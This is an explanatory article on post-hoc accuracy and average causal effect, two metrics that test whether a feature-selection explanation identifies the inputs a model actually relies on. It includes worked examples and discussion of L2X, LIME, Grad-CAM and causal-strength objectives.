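# Average causal effect and post-hoc accuracy: two metrics for whether an explanation finds the features a model uses

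## Explanations as lists of features, and how a list can be tested

Post-hoc accuracy and average causal effect (ACE) are two metrics for explanations that list the few input features that mattered for a single decision by a machine-learning model, such as ten words of a review or four patches of an image. Such an explanation can look right but be wrong about the model, so both metrics test the list on the model itself. The tester blanks out everything that is not on the list and runs the model again. Post-hoc accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model gives the same label as before. ACE is the average difference between the probability the model gives a label from the listed features and the probability it gives from a random list of the same length.

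### A film review and ten words

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced post-hoc accuracy in *Learning to Explain*, where they trained a neural network to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The 50,000 reviews average 231 words, and the network is right on about 90% of those set aside for testing. One review praises Ray Liotta and Tom Hulce as twin brothers in Baltimore, and the network labels it positive. A second program, called an explainer, then returns ten words of the review as the ones that most influenced that label. The network is the model being explained, and it stays fixed while the explainer works.

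The explanation concerns the model's label, whether or not that label is correct. Chen and colleagues also give an example of a review that dismisses Bollywood as a parasite of Hollywood. The network labelled it positive, although the reviewer clearly disliked the film. A good explainer should return the words that caused the wrong label, even if they seem odd as evidence of praise.

Let x be an input with features x_1 to x_d, here the words of one review. The explainer selects a set S of k features, here ten words, and x_S is the input with only those features kept. The model assigns label y the probability P(y|x) from the whole input and P(y|x_S) from the selected features. The model's own label for x is the y with the highest P(y|x).

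For images, a feature is usually a block of pixels, since a single pixel means little to a reader. Chen and colleagues divided 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten 3s and 8s into 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels and had their explainer select four of them. Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021) used patches of the same size in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, where they introduced the version of ACE described here.

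### Scores and selections

Most explainers score every feature, and a few select a subset directly. Keeping the k highest-scoring features turns scores into a subset. If the scores are for pixels but the list should contain patches, Panda and colleagues first average the scores within each patch.

Reducing scores to a list of the top k features loses information. Scores often carry a sign, which a bare list drops. In one illustration of a flu diagnosis, a sneeze and a headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The k features with the best individual scores are also not always the best group of k. Chen and colleagues built an artificial data set in which the label depends on the product of two numbers, which together give a good deal of information about the label but separately give none. An explainer that selects a subset can judge features as a group, but it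 has to approximate because there are too many groups to try. A review of 231 words contains about 10^17 different sets of ten.

Several explainers recur in the literature on the two metrics. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied gradient saliency to image classifiers, scoring each pixel by how steeply the model's score for a class changes as that pixel changes. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights each grid of activity in a late layer of an image network by its influence on the class score, then adds the weighted grids into a coarse heat map. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) makes thousands of copies of the input with random words or image regions missing, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear formula whose weights are the scores. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017,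 *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*) scores a feature by how much the model's expected output changes when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

The fifth kind is the trained selector, a separate neural network that learns from many inputs which k features to pick. Training takes time, but afterward the selector explains an input in a single pass, while LIME and SHAP run the model many times. Chen and colleagues train their selector, L2X, to pick the features that carry as much information as possible about the model's output. Panda and colleagues instead train theirs so that the features it leaves out predict that output as badly as possible.

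### Why a convincing picture is weak evidence

These methods often return different lists for the same decision, so a user needs some way to choose among them. A user who judges a list by whether the highlighted words or pixels make sense is comparing it with their own idea of what should matter, and the model may have relied on something else.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to output "wolf" for any picture with snow or a light background at the bottom. When it is given a husky in snow, the correct explanation of its output is therefore the snow. An explanation that highlighted the husky's muzzle would look far more sensible but would be false.

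Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that looking at a heat map is a poor way to judge whether it reflects what a model has learned. They compared maps from several explainers with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model, and found some of them strikingly similar. They then replaced the learned weights of an image network with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning ought to change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative gradients, did not. With two other methods, which multiply gradients by the input, a viewer could miss the change because the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible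 after several rounds of randomisation, even though the signed scores had lost their correlation with the original ones almost at once.

The results for particular methods are open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version in which each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. This changes which explainers pass, but it doesn't make visual inspection more reliable.

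The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a more recent example. Its demonstration network learned to rely on a marker added to the training images, and it classifies 98% of images correctly with the marker and 63% without. When the marker is absent, the peak of the Grad-CAM map still falls on the marker's usual place 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a saliency map. The textbook counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, which is reasonable because its readers know how the network was trained. Someone with only the maps would see a bright spot where there is no marker, and would probably dismiss the better explanation as an error.

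The usual terms for the distinction are faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model produced its prediction may be worse than no explanation. They give the example of a judge who receives such an explanation along with a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

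An explanation can also improve users' decisions without identifying the features the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and so make better decisions, but the highlights would not show which words the model used. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text collections in which people have marked the supporting passages, treats agreement with those passages only as a measure of plausibility. In its results, the scores that agreed best with people were often not the ones whose selected words most affected the model's output.

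Nobody can observe faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, reports that researchers rely on proxies with differing assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary across models and tasks. Post-hoc accuracy and ACE are two such proxies. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, tests that erase parts of an input assume that some parts matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Language often violates the second assumption. For example, the effect of "good" in a review depends on whether "not" comes before it.

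### The procedure that both metrics share

Both metrics follow the same five steps.

1. Select: the explainer takes an input x and returns k features, the set S.
2. Remove the rest: the tester puts a filler in place of every feature outside S, which gives x_S.
3. Run the model again, this time on x_S.
4. Compare the new output with a reference.
5. Average the result over many inputs.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of scoring methods, describes much the same sequence as the generic way to evaluate an explainer. Many other metrics use it too, though some remove the selected features instead of keeping them. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) separates these two kinds of test, and DeYoung and colleagues use both. Sufficiency measures how well the model keeps its confidence in its original label when only the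 selected features remain, and comprehensiveness measures how far that confidence falls when they are removed. In an example from Hsia and colleagues, a model is 0.7 confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 0.4 confident after the highlighted words are removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. Post-hoc accuracy and ACE both keep the selected features and remove the others.

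Each step requires the tester to make a choice, so two teams can report the same metric while measuring rather different things.

The selection step requires choosing k and the size of a feature. Chen and colleagues let the user choose k, and they select ten words, or one sentence when they explain a network that processes text sentence by sentence. DeYoung and colleagues set the list length to the average length of the passages that people marked. They also average scores over lists covering 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text. A longer list generally makes it easier for the model to recover its original label, so scores at different values of k are not comparable.

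Most models need a value for every feature, so a removed feature has to be replaced with a filler. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point this out in *Explaining by Removing* and count 26 explainers that face the same difficulty, since they also work by removing features and observing the output. In the film-review network, each word is a string of 50 numbers, and Chen and colleagues set those numbers to zero for the unselected words, about 221 words in an average review. LIME greys out image regions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a metric that instead adds random noise to the top-ranked features. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the choice of filler can change which explainer scores best.

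The natural choice for the rerun is the model being explained. However, ten words surrounded by blanks do not resemble any review in its training data, so its output may reflect the unusual input as much as the missing words. Some researchers therefore use an evaluator model for scoring, a separate network trained on inputs with random parts missing. Others remove the features from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Hsia and colleagues object that retraining produces a different model from the one to be explained.

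The comparison requires choosing a label and a reference. The label can be the one the model predicted or the true one. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists this choice among the decisions that affect results, along with the filler and the size of the pieces removed. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument supports using the predicted label, because true labels bring in human ideas of what the model should have done. Post-hoc accuracy uses the model's label on the whole input as the reference, while ACE uses a random selection of equal size.

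Removing almost anything disturbs a model, so the result of a deletion test is hard to interpret without a random reference. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a deletion test on 200 images of hand signs. The researchers deleted pixels step by step and summarised the probability of the predicted sign over the whole deletion, so a lower score means the probability fell faster. The score was 0.081 when they deleted pixels in Grad-CAM's order and 0.211 when they deleted them in random order.

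Averaging the individual test results gives a score for the explainer on one collection of inputs, but it does not guarantee that any single explanation is right. If post-hoc accuracy on the film reviews is 0.9, the selected words lead the network to a different label on one review in ten, and the average does not show which reviews those are.

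## Post-hoc accuracy: does the model give the same label from the selected features alone?

Post-hoc accuracy is a count of matches between the model's label for the whole input and its label for the selected features alone. Panda and colleagues write it as

post-hoc accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[ argmax_y P(y|x_S) = argmax_y P(y|x) ]

The sum runs over the N test inputs, argmax_y is the label with the highest probability, and 1[...] equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 when they differ. The accuracy is called post-hoc because Chen and colleagues compute it after the explainer selects the features.

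The calculation follows the five steps that both metrics share, on test inputs kept out of training. It doesn't use true labels, so it also works on unlabelled inputs. It uses only the top label from the model's output.

### Ten reviews worked by hand

Suppose a model labels ten film reviews as positive or negative, and an explainer picks ten words from each review. The figures are made up, and each number in brackets is the probability the model gives the label next to it.

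| Review | True label | Model's label from the whole review | Model's label from the ten words | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive (0.98) | positive (0.91) | yes |
| 2 | positive | positive (0.95) | positive (0.52) | yes |
| 3 | positive | positive (0.88) | positive (0.85) | yes |
| 4 | positive | positive (0.55) | negative (0.52) | no |
| 5 | positive | negative (0.70) | negative (0.78) | yes |
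| 6 | negative | negative (0.97) | negative (0.90) | yes |
| 7 | negative | negative (0.92) | negative (0.65) | yes |
| 8 | negative | negative (0.88) | positive (0.71) | no |
| 9 | negative | positive (0.81) | positive (0.77) | yes |
| 10 | negative | positive (0.66) | negative (0.60) | no |

Seven of the ten pairs match, so post-hoc accuracy is 0.7. The model is wrong about reviews 5, 9 and 10. On reviews 5 and 9, it makes the same mistake from the ten words alone, and both count as matches because the explanation is supposed to account for what the model did. On review 10, it gives the correct label from the ten words, which counts as a miss. Scoring against the true labels would reverse all three results and give 0.6.

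*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example like review 10. A reviewer calls an Australian film of Macbeth "a vacant effort", but the model labels the review positive. L2X, Chen and colleagues' selector, picked that phrase, and the model labeled the phrase alone negative. A reader might well think L2X had found the review's main point, but it had not found what made the model label the review positive.

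The same case also shows that a single match can be weak evidence that an explanation found the features the model uses. Bai and colleagues ran a version of L2X that receives the model's label as an extra input. It tended to pick words such as "and", or rare words such as "Aussie" that the model cannot distinguish from other unknown words. The model returned "positive" from the selected words, which counts as a match, but a two-class model has to return one of its two labels even when the input is nearly empty.

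### The objective behind L2X

Chen and colleagues devised post-hoc accuracy to test L2X, whose training objective is similar but not identical. The information that L2X maximises is mutual information, which measures how far knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If a model labels half of all reviews positive, ten words that settle its label carry one bit of information about it, and ten words that have no bearing on the label carry zero. For selected features X_S and model output Y,

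I(X_S; Y) = E[ log P(Y|X_S) / P(Y) ] = E[ log P(Y|X_S) ] + constant

The constant depends only on how often the model gives each label, so the explainer can raise the total only by raising the first term. Chen and colleagues prove that, for each input x, the best possible explainer chooses the set S that minimises the expected value of log 1/P(Y|x_S), where Y is drawn from the model's output distribution given all of x. These are the features that make the model's output least surprising on average.

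Nobody can compute P(Y|X_S) exactly for a realistic model. For a film review it would mean averaging the model's output over every review that could contain those ten words in those places. Chen and colleagues therefore train a second network, the approximator, whose prediction Q(Y|X_S) stands in for it. For any Q,

E[ log P(Y|X_S) ] ≥ E[ log Q(Y|X_S) ]

and the two sides are equal only when Q and P are the same. The right-hand side is called a variational lower bound. Raising it guarantees a higher minimum for the mutual information, although the bound can be loose if the approximator is poor.

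Neural networks learn by small adjustments, but a feature is either selected or not, so L2X uses a soft mask during training. The selector gives every feature a weight. L2X then perturbs the weights with random noise and uses a softmax function to turn them into proportions that fall almost entirely on one feature. Repeating this step k times and keeping each feature's largest value gives a mask with about k entries near 1 and the rest near 0. The approximator receives the input multiplied by this mask and learns to predict the model's probabilities, while the selector learns to choose features that make the prediction easier. Both networks train together on unlabelled inputs. Afterwards, the user discards the approximator and keeps the k features with the highest weights.

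### How close the objective is to the metric

The objective depends on the model's full probabilities, while post-hoc accuracy depends only on its top label. Suppose the model gives a review a 0.6 probability of being positive. The objective for that review is 0.6 log Q(positive) + 0.4 log Q(negative). Using natural logarithms, it is highest, at −0.67, when Q(positive) is also 0.6. It falls slightly to −0.72 when Q(positive) is 0.45, and much further, to −1.85, when Q(positive) is 0.99. If the model itself returned those values from the ten words, post-hoc accuracy would count 0.45 as a miss, because the label would change to negative, and 0.99 as a match.

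The two also use different networks to process the selected features. L2X trains with the approximator, but post-hoc accuracy uses the model being explained. These networks can give very different results. *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar selector for film reviews, with an added component that trains it to leave as little useful information as possible in the unselected words. Without that component, an approximator trained on the selected words recovered the model's label on 99.33% of reviews, but the model itself, given the same words, repeated its label on only 78.31%. Chen and colleagues were right to test with the model, because an approximator can learn to predict the label from the pattern of the selection as well as from the words.

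A high score for L2X is still less surprising than one for LIME or gradient saliency, because L2X, unlike the other two, is trained on an objective close to what post-hoc accuracy measures.

### What Chen and colleagues measured

They applied the metric to three models. The first was the film-review model described earlier, a convolutional network that detects short runs of words. They trained it on 25,000 reviews and kept another 25,000 for testing. When given only ten selected words per review, about 4% of the average text, the network gave the same label as it had for the full review 90.8% of the time.

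The second model processed the same reviews with two recurrent networks, a type that takes its input in order. The first turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and the second processed those lists in sequence. L2X could select only one sentence per review, out of an average of 10.7. The results table gives a post-hoc accuracy of 84.9%, but the text gives 84.4%. The lower figure is probably a mistake, since the table lists 84.4% for the separate test with human readers.

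The third was a small image network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.7% test accuracy. L2X selected four of the 49 patches in each of 1,984 test images, and the network gave 95.8% of the images the same label from those patches alone. The selected patches often covered the places where a 3 is open and an 8 is closed.

Chen and colleagues reported these scores only for L2X, so their results do not show whether another explainer would have done as well. Liang and colleagues later ran the ten-word test on a similar review network. L2X scored 89.23%, LIME 89.75%, plain gradients 85.58% and their own method 98.48%. On this evidence, about 90% is an ordinary score for this task. Panda and colleagues found a clear gap between L2X and gradient-based methods on the 3s and 8s. At four patches, L2X scored 0.942 and their own method 0.953, compared with 0.868 for gradient saliency and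 0.804 for Grad-CAM.

### Measures that resemble it

Several papers measure accuracy from selected features, but their metrics differ from post-hoc accuracy in which network takes the features as input, which label counts as correct, or both. Liang and colleagues distinguish two versions, FS-M and FS-A. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports two others, ACC and eACC.

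| Measure | Network that reads the selected features | Label that counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc accuracy, also FS-M | the model being explained | the model's own label |
| FS-A | an approximator trained on the selected features | the model's own label |
| ACC | a predictor trained together with the selector | the true label |
| eACC | an evaluator model trained on randomly masked inputs | the true label |

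The choice of network used to predict labels from the selected features can alone turn a good result into a poor one. Jethani and colleagues applied L2X to chest X-rays to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. Given ten selected regions, the predictor trained alongside the selector was right on 75.0% of images, close to the 78.0% of a model that saw the whole X-ray. The evaluator model was right on only 54.0% given the same regions. In a more extreme case, L2X's own predictor classified digits from one selected pixel.

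Using the true label instead of the model's changes the purpose of the test. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, measure how well their method's own predictor identifies people who defaulted on credit card payments. That suits someone who wants to know which features predict default. *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)* (2022) argues that the aim is to extract useful features and that imitating an existing model may be unnecessary. But someone who has to explain why a particular model refused an application needs that model's label.

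Researchers have also used the original count on language models that outsiders can query but not inspect. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) gave 100 invented client profiles to eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. For each profile, the models recommended one of 13 financial advisors and named the three client features that had influenced them most. To test a feature, the researchers kept its value, marked the other 17 as unknown, and ran the model three times. Their sufficiency score is the share of these runs that gave the original advisor. This is post-hoc accuracy with k = 1, averaged over repeated runs of one input instead of over many inputs. In 58.1% of responses, at least one feature that the model had not named scored higher than the lowest-scoring of the three it had named.

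### Limits that follow from the formula

Post-hoc accuracy does not account for how confident the model is. In the worked example, the model's confidence in its label for review 2 falls from 0.95 to 0.52 and the pair still counts as a match, while on review 4 the probability of "positive" falls only from 0.55 to 0.48 and the pair counts as a miss. Sufficiency avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses a version of sufficiency in which a lower value is better, because a lower value means the selected features come closer to restoring the original confidence. Post-hoc accuracy has the practical advantage of working when a model returns an answer without a probability.

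Scores at different values of k are not comparable. If the explainer selects every feature, x_S is the same as x and post-hoc accuracy is exactly 1. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) notes that the full set of features is always a sufficient explanation, which is why most researchers look for the smallest sufficient set. Even when every explainer gets the same k, a comparison at a single value can mislead. Panda and colleagues tested a network that distinguishes T-shirts from shoes. With four patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.589 and gradient saliency 0.558. With eight, Grad-CAM scored 0.679 and saliency 0.927. Reporting the score over a range of k would show the reversal.

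A fixed k can also force L2X to select irrelevant features. Ellinson and colleagues point out that L2X needs the same k for every input, although some decisions depend on more features than others. In some of their artificial data sets, the label depends on five features for half of the inputs and on three for the rest. With k = 5, L2X must select at least two irrelevant features for every input in the second half. These features don't lower post-hoc accuracy as long as the label stays the same.

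A match does not show that the model needed the selected features either. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the model repeated its label on 89.75% of reviews when it was given only LIME's ten words, and on 82.13% when it was given everything except those words. Film reviews are repetitive, so many different sets of words can be enough for the same label.

A post-hoc accuracy score means little without knowing what chance would give. Suppose a two-class model labels a share p of whole inputs positive and, independently, a share q of masked inputs positive. The expected post-hoc accuracy is then pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If p is one half, this equals one half whatever q is, so even a useless explainer should score about 50% on a balanced two-class task. With ten equally common labels, chance would be about 10%. Scores can also fall below chance. In tests by Liang and colleagues on the film reviews,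 SHAP scored 50.17% and another explainer, INFD, scored 40.50%, so the words INFD selected led the model to the opposite label more often than to the same one.

If the model favours one label, chance can be far higher. With p at 0.9 and q at 1, the formula gives 0.9 for an explainer that has found nothing. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2021) may have found a case of this in *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks*. They tested five explainers on a model that judges whether two sentences are paraphrases and is right only 68.3% of the time, and all five had extremely high post-hoc accuracy. The researchers suggest that almost any words would have reproduced the model's wrong answers. It seems simpler to suppose that the model gives most pairs the same label regardless of the words, which would produce the same pattern. In either case, testing the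 same number of randomly chosen words would have exposed the problem, but post-hoc accuracy does not include that test.

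## Average causal effect: how far do the selected features move the model's output?

Average causal effect is a standard quantity in statistics, where it measures how much an outcome changes on average when someone switches a cause on or off. For a cause X that is either 0 or 1 and an outcome Y, it is

ACE = E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]

E stands for an average. The do-operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets X to the given value, regardless of what it would otherwise have been. The ordinary average E[Y | X = 1] covers the cases where X happened to be 1, which may differ from the other cases in ways besides X.

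Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues give the example, in *Quantifying causal influences* (2012), of a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who also ask for it more often because they fear infection more. Suppose half of a population is old, and 80% of the old but only 20% of the young take the vaccine. The vaccine cuts the risk of infection from 50% to 40% for the old and from 20% to 5% for the young. Then 33% of vaccinated people fall ill, compared with 26% of the unvaccinated, so the vaccine looks harmful. But if everyone took it, 22.5% would fall ill, and if nobody did, 35% would, so the ACE is −0.125. A randomised trial estimates the same two averages by assigning the vaccine at random.

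### Intervening on a model's input

Trials are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical. With a model, the tester can change one input, keep the others fixed and run the model again. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) therefore treats giving a model an input as an intervention, which makes even LIME's comparison of inputs and outputs causal.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate the true features of an object from the inputs that a program receives. The true features may affect one another in ways nobody understands. The inputs can take any values the tester likes, and the only causal fact needed is that they determine the output. For a model f and a chosen set of inputs T,

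E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[ f(x_T, X_rest) ]

so the tester fixes the inputs in T and averages the output over the values that the remaining inputs normally take.

Their example is a model with two binary inputs that returns the first and ignores the second. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value is equally common. Among cases where the second input is 1, the average output is 1, because the first input is also 1. If the tester instead sets the second input to 1 and lets the first vary as usual, the average output stays at 1/2. When both inputs are 1, SHAP scores based on averages over matching cases would credit the ignored input with 1/4, while scores based on averages after setting the input correctly give it zero.

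The average causal effect describes how the model responds when a feature changes, and the world may not respond the same way. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use the example of ice cream sales and drownings, which both rise in hot weather. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will predict more of them if someone enters a higher sales figure, even though selling more ice cream doesn't cause drownings. Ice cream sales are still the correct explanation of the model's prediction. *CAS* (2026) also distinguishes explaining a prediction from estimating what an action would achieve. A feature can be highly predictive because it stands in for something else, without being a cause that anyone can act on.

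### One input against a baseline

*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya et al., 2019) applies ACE to the inputs of neural networks. It treats the network as a causal model in which each layer causes the next. Substituting each layer's formula into the next removes the hidden layers and leaves the output as a function of the inputs alone.

Most inputs to a network are continuous, so there is no obvious 0 and 1 to compare. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore compare one value α of input x_i with a baseline:

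ACE(x_i = α) = E[y | do(x_i = α)] − baseline_i

The baseline is the average of E[y | do(x_i = α)] over all values of α between the input's lowest and highest, each equally likely. Suppose a model returns the product ab, a ranges from 0 to 4, and b averages 5. Setting a to 3 gives an average output of 3 × 5 = 15. The average of a over its range is 2, so the baseline is 2 × 5 = 10, and the ACE of a = 3 is 15 − 10 = 5. An input that never affects the output has an ACE of zero at every value.

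Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the same product to criticise integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. With the reference at a = 2 and b = 2, a = 3 gets an attribution of about 3.5 when b is 5 and about 51 when b is 100. They call this misleading because a is the same in both cases, but whether it is misleading depends on the question. When b is 100, raising a by one adds 100 to the output, so a matters more for that input. Their ACE averages out this difference, so it is better suited to describing the model in general than to explaining a single decision.

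Computing the average exactly would require running the model on the whole data set for every value of every input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate it with the output at the average input plus a correction for how strongly the model's output curves and how much the inputs vary together. A further shortcut reduced the time for one such calculation on a digit classifier from 3.04 seconds to 0.04 seconds.

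In one test, the researchers trained a small recurrent network on sequences in which only the first three numbers were relevant to the label. For one sequence, ACE gave these numbers 0.48, 0.72 and 0, while integrated gradients gave 0.51, 0.28 and 0.2. To check ACE's zero for the third number, they replaced each number with noise in a million sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed nine, and replacing the third changed none. The network evidently did not use the third number, consistent with its ACE of 0. The check gives less support to ACE's ranking of the second number above the first.

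The method assumes that the inputs do not cause one another, although they may share a common cause. This is reasonable for images, since painting over one part of a picture does not change the neighbouring pixels. The assumption fails for inputs such as a person's education and income, because education can affect income. For such cases, *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) splits an input's total effect into a direct part and a part that passes through the other inputs.

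### Selected features against random ones

The version of ACE in Panda and colleagues' four-page workshop paper scores a whole set of features at once and uses a random set as the baseline. For one input x, the individual causal effect (ICE) is

ICE(x) = P(y|x_S) − P(y|x_random)

where x_random keeps k randomly chosen patches of the same image and blanks the rest. ACE is the average of ICE over the validation set, a collection of images kept out of training. Both terms come from interventions on the model's input. The only difference between them is which k patches survive.

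The table uses the same ten invented reviews as the earlier post-hoc accuracy calculation. For each review, it gives the probability of the model's own label from the ten selected words and from ten random words.

| Review | Model's label | From the selected words | From random words | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 0.91 | 0.62 | +0.29 |
| 2 | positive | 0.52 | 0.58 | −0.06 |
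| 3 | positive | 0.85 | 0.55 | +0.30 |
| 4 | positive | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| 5 | negative | 0.78 | 0.47 | +0.31 |
| 6 | negative | 0.90 | 0.66 | +0.24 |
| 7 | negative | 0.65 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| 8 | negative | 0.29 | 0.52 | −0.23 |
| 9 | positive | 0.77 | 0.51 | +0.26 |
| 10 | positive | 0.40 | 0.54 | −0.14 |
| Average | | 0.655 | 0.555 | +0.10 |

On average, the selected words raise the probability of the model's label by 10 percentage points over random words.

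Panda and colleagues do not say whether y in their formula is the predicted label or the true one. With two classes, swapping the labels reverses the sign of the individual effect, so the choice matters for every input the model gets wrong. In the example, the model gets reviews 5, 9 and 10 wrong. If y is the true label, their effects become −0.31, −0.26 and +0.14, and ACE falls from 0.10 to 0.014. The choice hardly affects Panda and colleagues' results on handwritten digits, where their model is 99.74% accurate, but it could shift their results on photographs of birds and trucks, where accuracy is 94%. As with post-hoc accuracy, the predicted label is the better choice.

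### How to read a value of ACE

The highest possible ACE is 1 minus the average probability from random features, because P(y|x_S) cannot exceed 1. In the example the maximum is 0.445, so a score of 0.10 is a little under a quarter of what is possible. If random features give an average probability of 0.5 on a two-class task and 0.1 on a ten-class task, the maximums are 0.5 and 0.9, so an ACE of 0.4 would be excellent on the first task and mediocre on the second. Panda and colleagues report only the difference, not the average probability from random features that readers would need to account for this.

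Values at different k are not comparable either. A larger random selection usually contains more of what the model needs, which lowers the highest ACE an explainer can reach. It also overlaps more with the explainer's selection. On an image of 49 patches, two sets of four share 0.33 patches on average, and two sets of eight share 1.3. When k covers the whole image, the two selections are identical, so ACE is zero, whereas post-hoc accuracy is 1. These effects may be why the ACE of Panda and colleagues' own selector on the digits barely changed between four patches (0.351) and eight (0.353).

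A negative value means that the selected features support the label less well than random ones do. They may still matter a great deal to the model but push it towards another label when they appear alone, as in review 8.

Opposite effects cancel in ACE, so if the selected features raise the probability by 0.3 on half of the inputs and lower it by 0.3 on the other half, ACE is zero. The textbook version of ACE has the same weakness. In an example from the 2012 paper by Janzing and colleagues, an output is 1 when exactly one of two independent coin tosses comes up heads. Turning over either coin always changes the output, but each coin's average effect is zero because changing it from tails to heads raises the output as often as it lowers it.

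Some researchers avoid cancellation by measuring only the size of each change. *Speech World Model* (2025) also calls its measure ACE, but averages the distance between the output probabilities before and after an intervention, which can never be negative. *Null importance* (2026) takes the largest difference between any two values of a feature. These measures detect any influence, but neither would answer Panda and colleagues' question. Two random selections nearly always give different outputs, so an explainer that picked patches at random would get a positive score from the distance but an expected score of zero from the signed difference.

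The random selections also add noise. Suppose the probability from random patches has a standard deviation of 0.3 from one draw to the next. An individual effect based on a single draw then has an error of about 0.3, so it is nearly useless for judging one explanation. Over 2,000 images with one draw each, the error in the average is only about 0.007. More draws per image would reduce the error, although there are 211,876 ways to choose four patches from 49. Panda and colleagues do not say how many draws they used. They report the spread over five runs for L2X and their own selector but not for Grad-CAM or gradient saliency, whose ACE also depends on random patches. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), which compares selected with random features inside a language model, does better. It resamples its results 5,000 times and reports a difference of 0.041 with an interval from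 0.014 to 0.067.

### The objective behind Panda and colleagues' selector

To train their selector, Panda and colleagues start from a measure of causal strength called the relative entropy distance, rather than from ACE. It comes from a 2012 paper by Janzing and colleagues, who reject the textbook ACE because of cases like the two coins. To measure the strength of the link from X to Y, one cuts the link and gives Y random values of X instead, each drawn as often as it normally occurs but independently of everything else. The strength is the distance between the original probability distribution and the one after the cut. In the vaccine example, cutting the link means handing out the same number of doses at random.

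Janzing and colleagues prove that, when Y has two causes X and Z,

strength of X → Y = I(X; Y | Z) + D

The first term is conditional mutual information, or how much X tells about Y once Z is known. The second, D, is never negative, and it is zero if X and Z are independent. Panda and colleagues assume that pixels depend only on other pixels in the same patch. The patches are then independent, D disappears, and the strength of a selected set S is

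I(X_S; Y | X_rest) = H(Y | X_rest) − H(Y | X)

H is the uncertainty about the output. The last term does not depend on S, so the best selection is the one whose removal leaves the output most uncertain.

Real patches are not independent, because a pen stroke that leaves one patch usually continues in the next. Janzing and colleagues show that conditional mutual information underestimates causal strength in such cases. If X is almost a copy of Z, it adds almost no information about Y once Z is known, even when Y depends heavily on X. A patch that can be predicted from its neighbours could therefore receive almost no credit.

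In practice, another approximation probably matters more. Panda and colleagues estimate P(Y|X_rest) by setting the selected patches to zero and running the model. The model does not fill in the missing strokes from the neighbouring patches, so a predictable patch can still get credit. The selector, which uses the same kind of soft mask as L2X, learns to minimise

Σ_y P(y|x) log P(y|x_rest)

averaged over the training images. If the model is sure that an image is a 3, this is simply the logarithm of the probability of "3" after removal. It is −0.69 when the model becomes completely unsure and −4.6 when the model gives "3" a probability of 0.01. Training therefore favours patches whose loss turns a 3 into a confident 8 over patches whose loss leaves the model undecided, although the derivation asked for uncertainty.

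*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) objects to the relative entropy distance itself because it does not answer a clear causal question. The version that Panda and colleagues actually compute does answer one, since it measures how much less likely the model's output is when these patches are blank.

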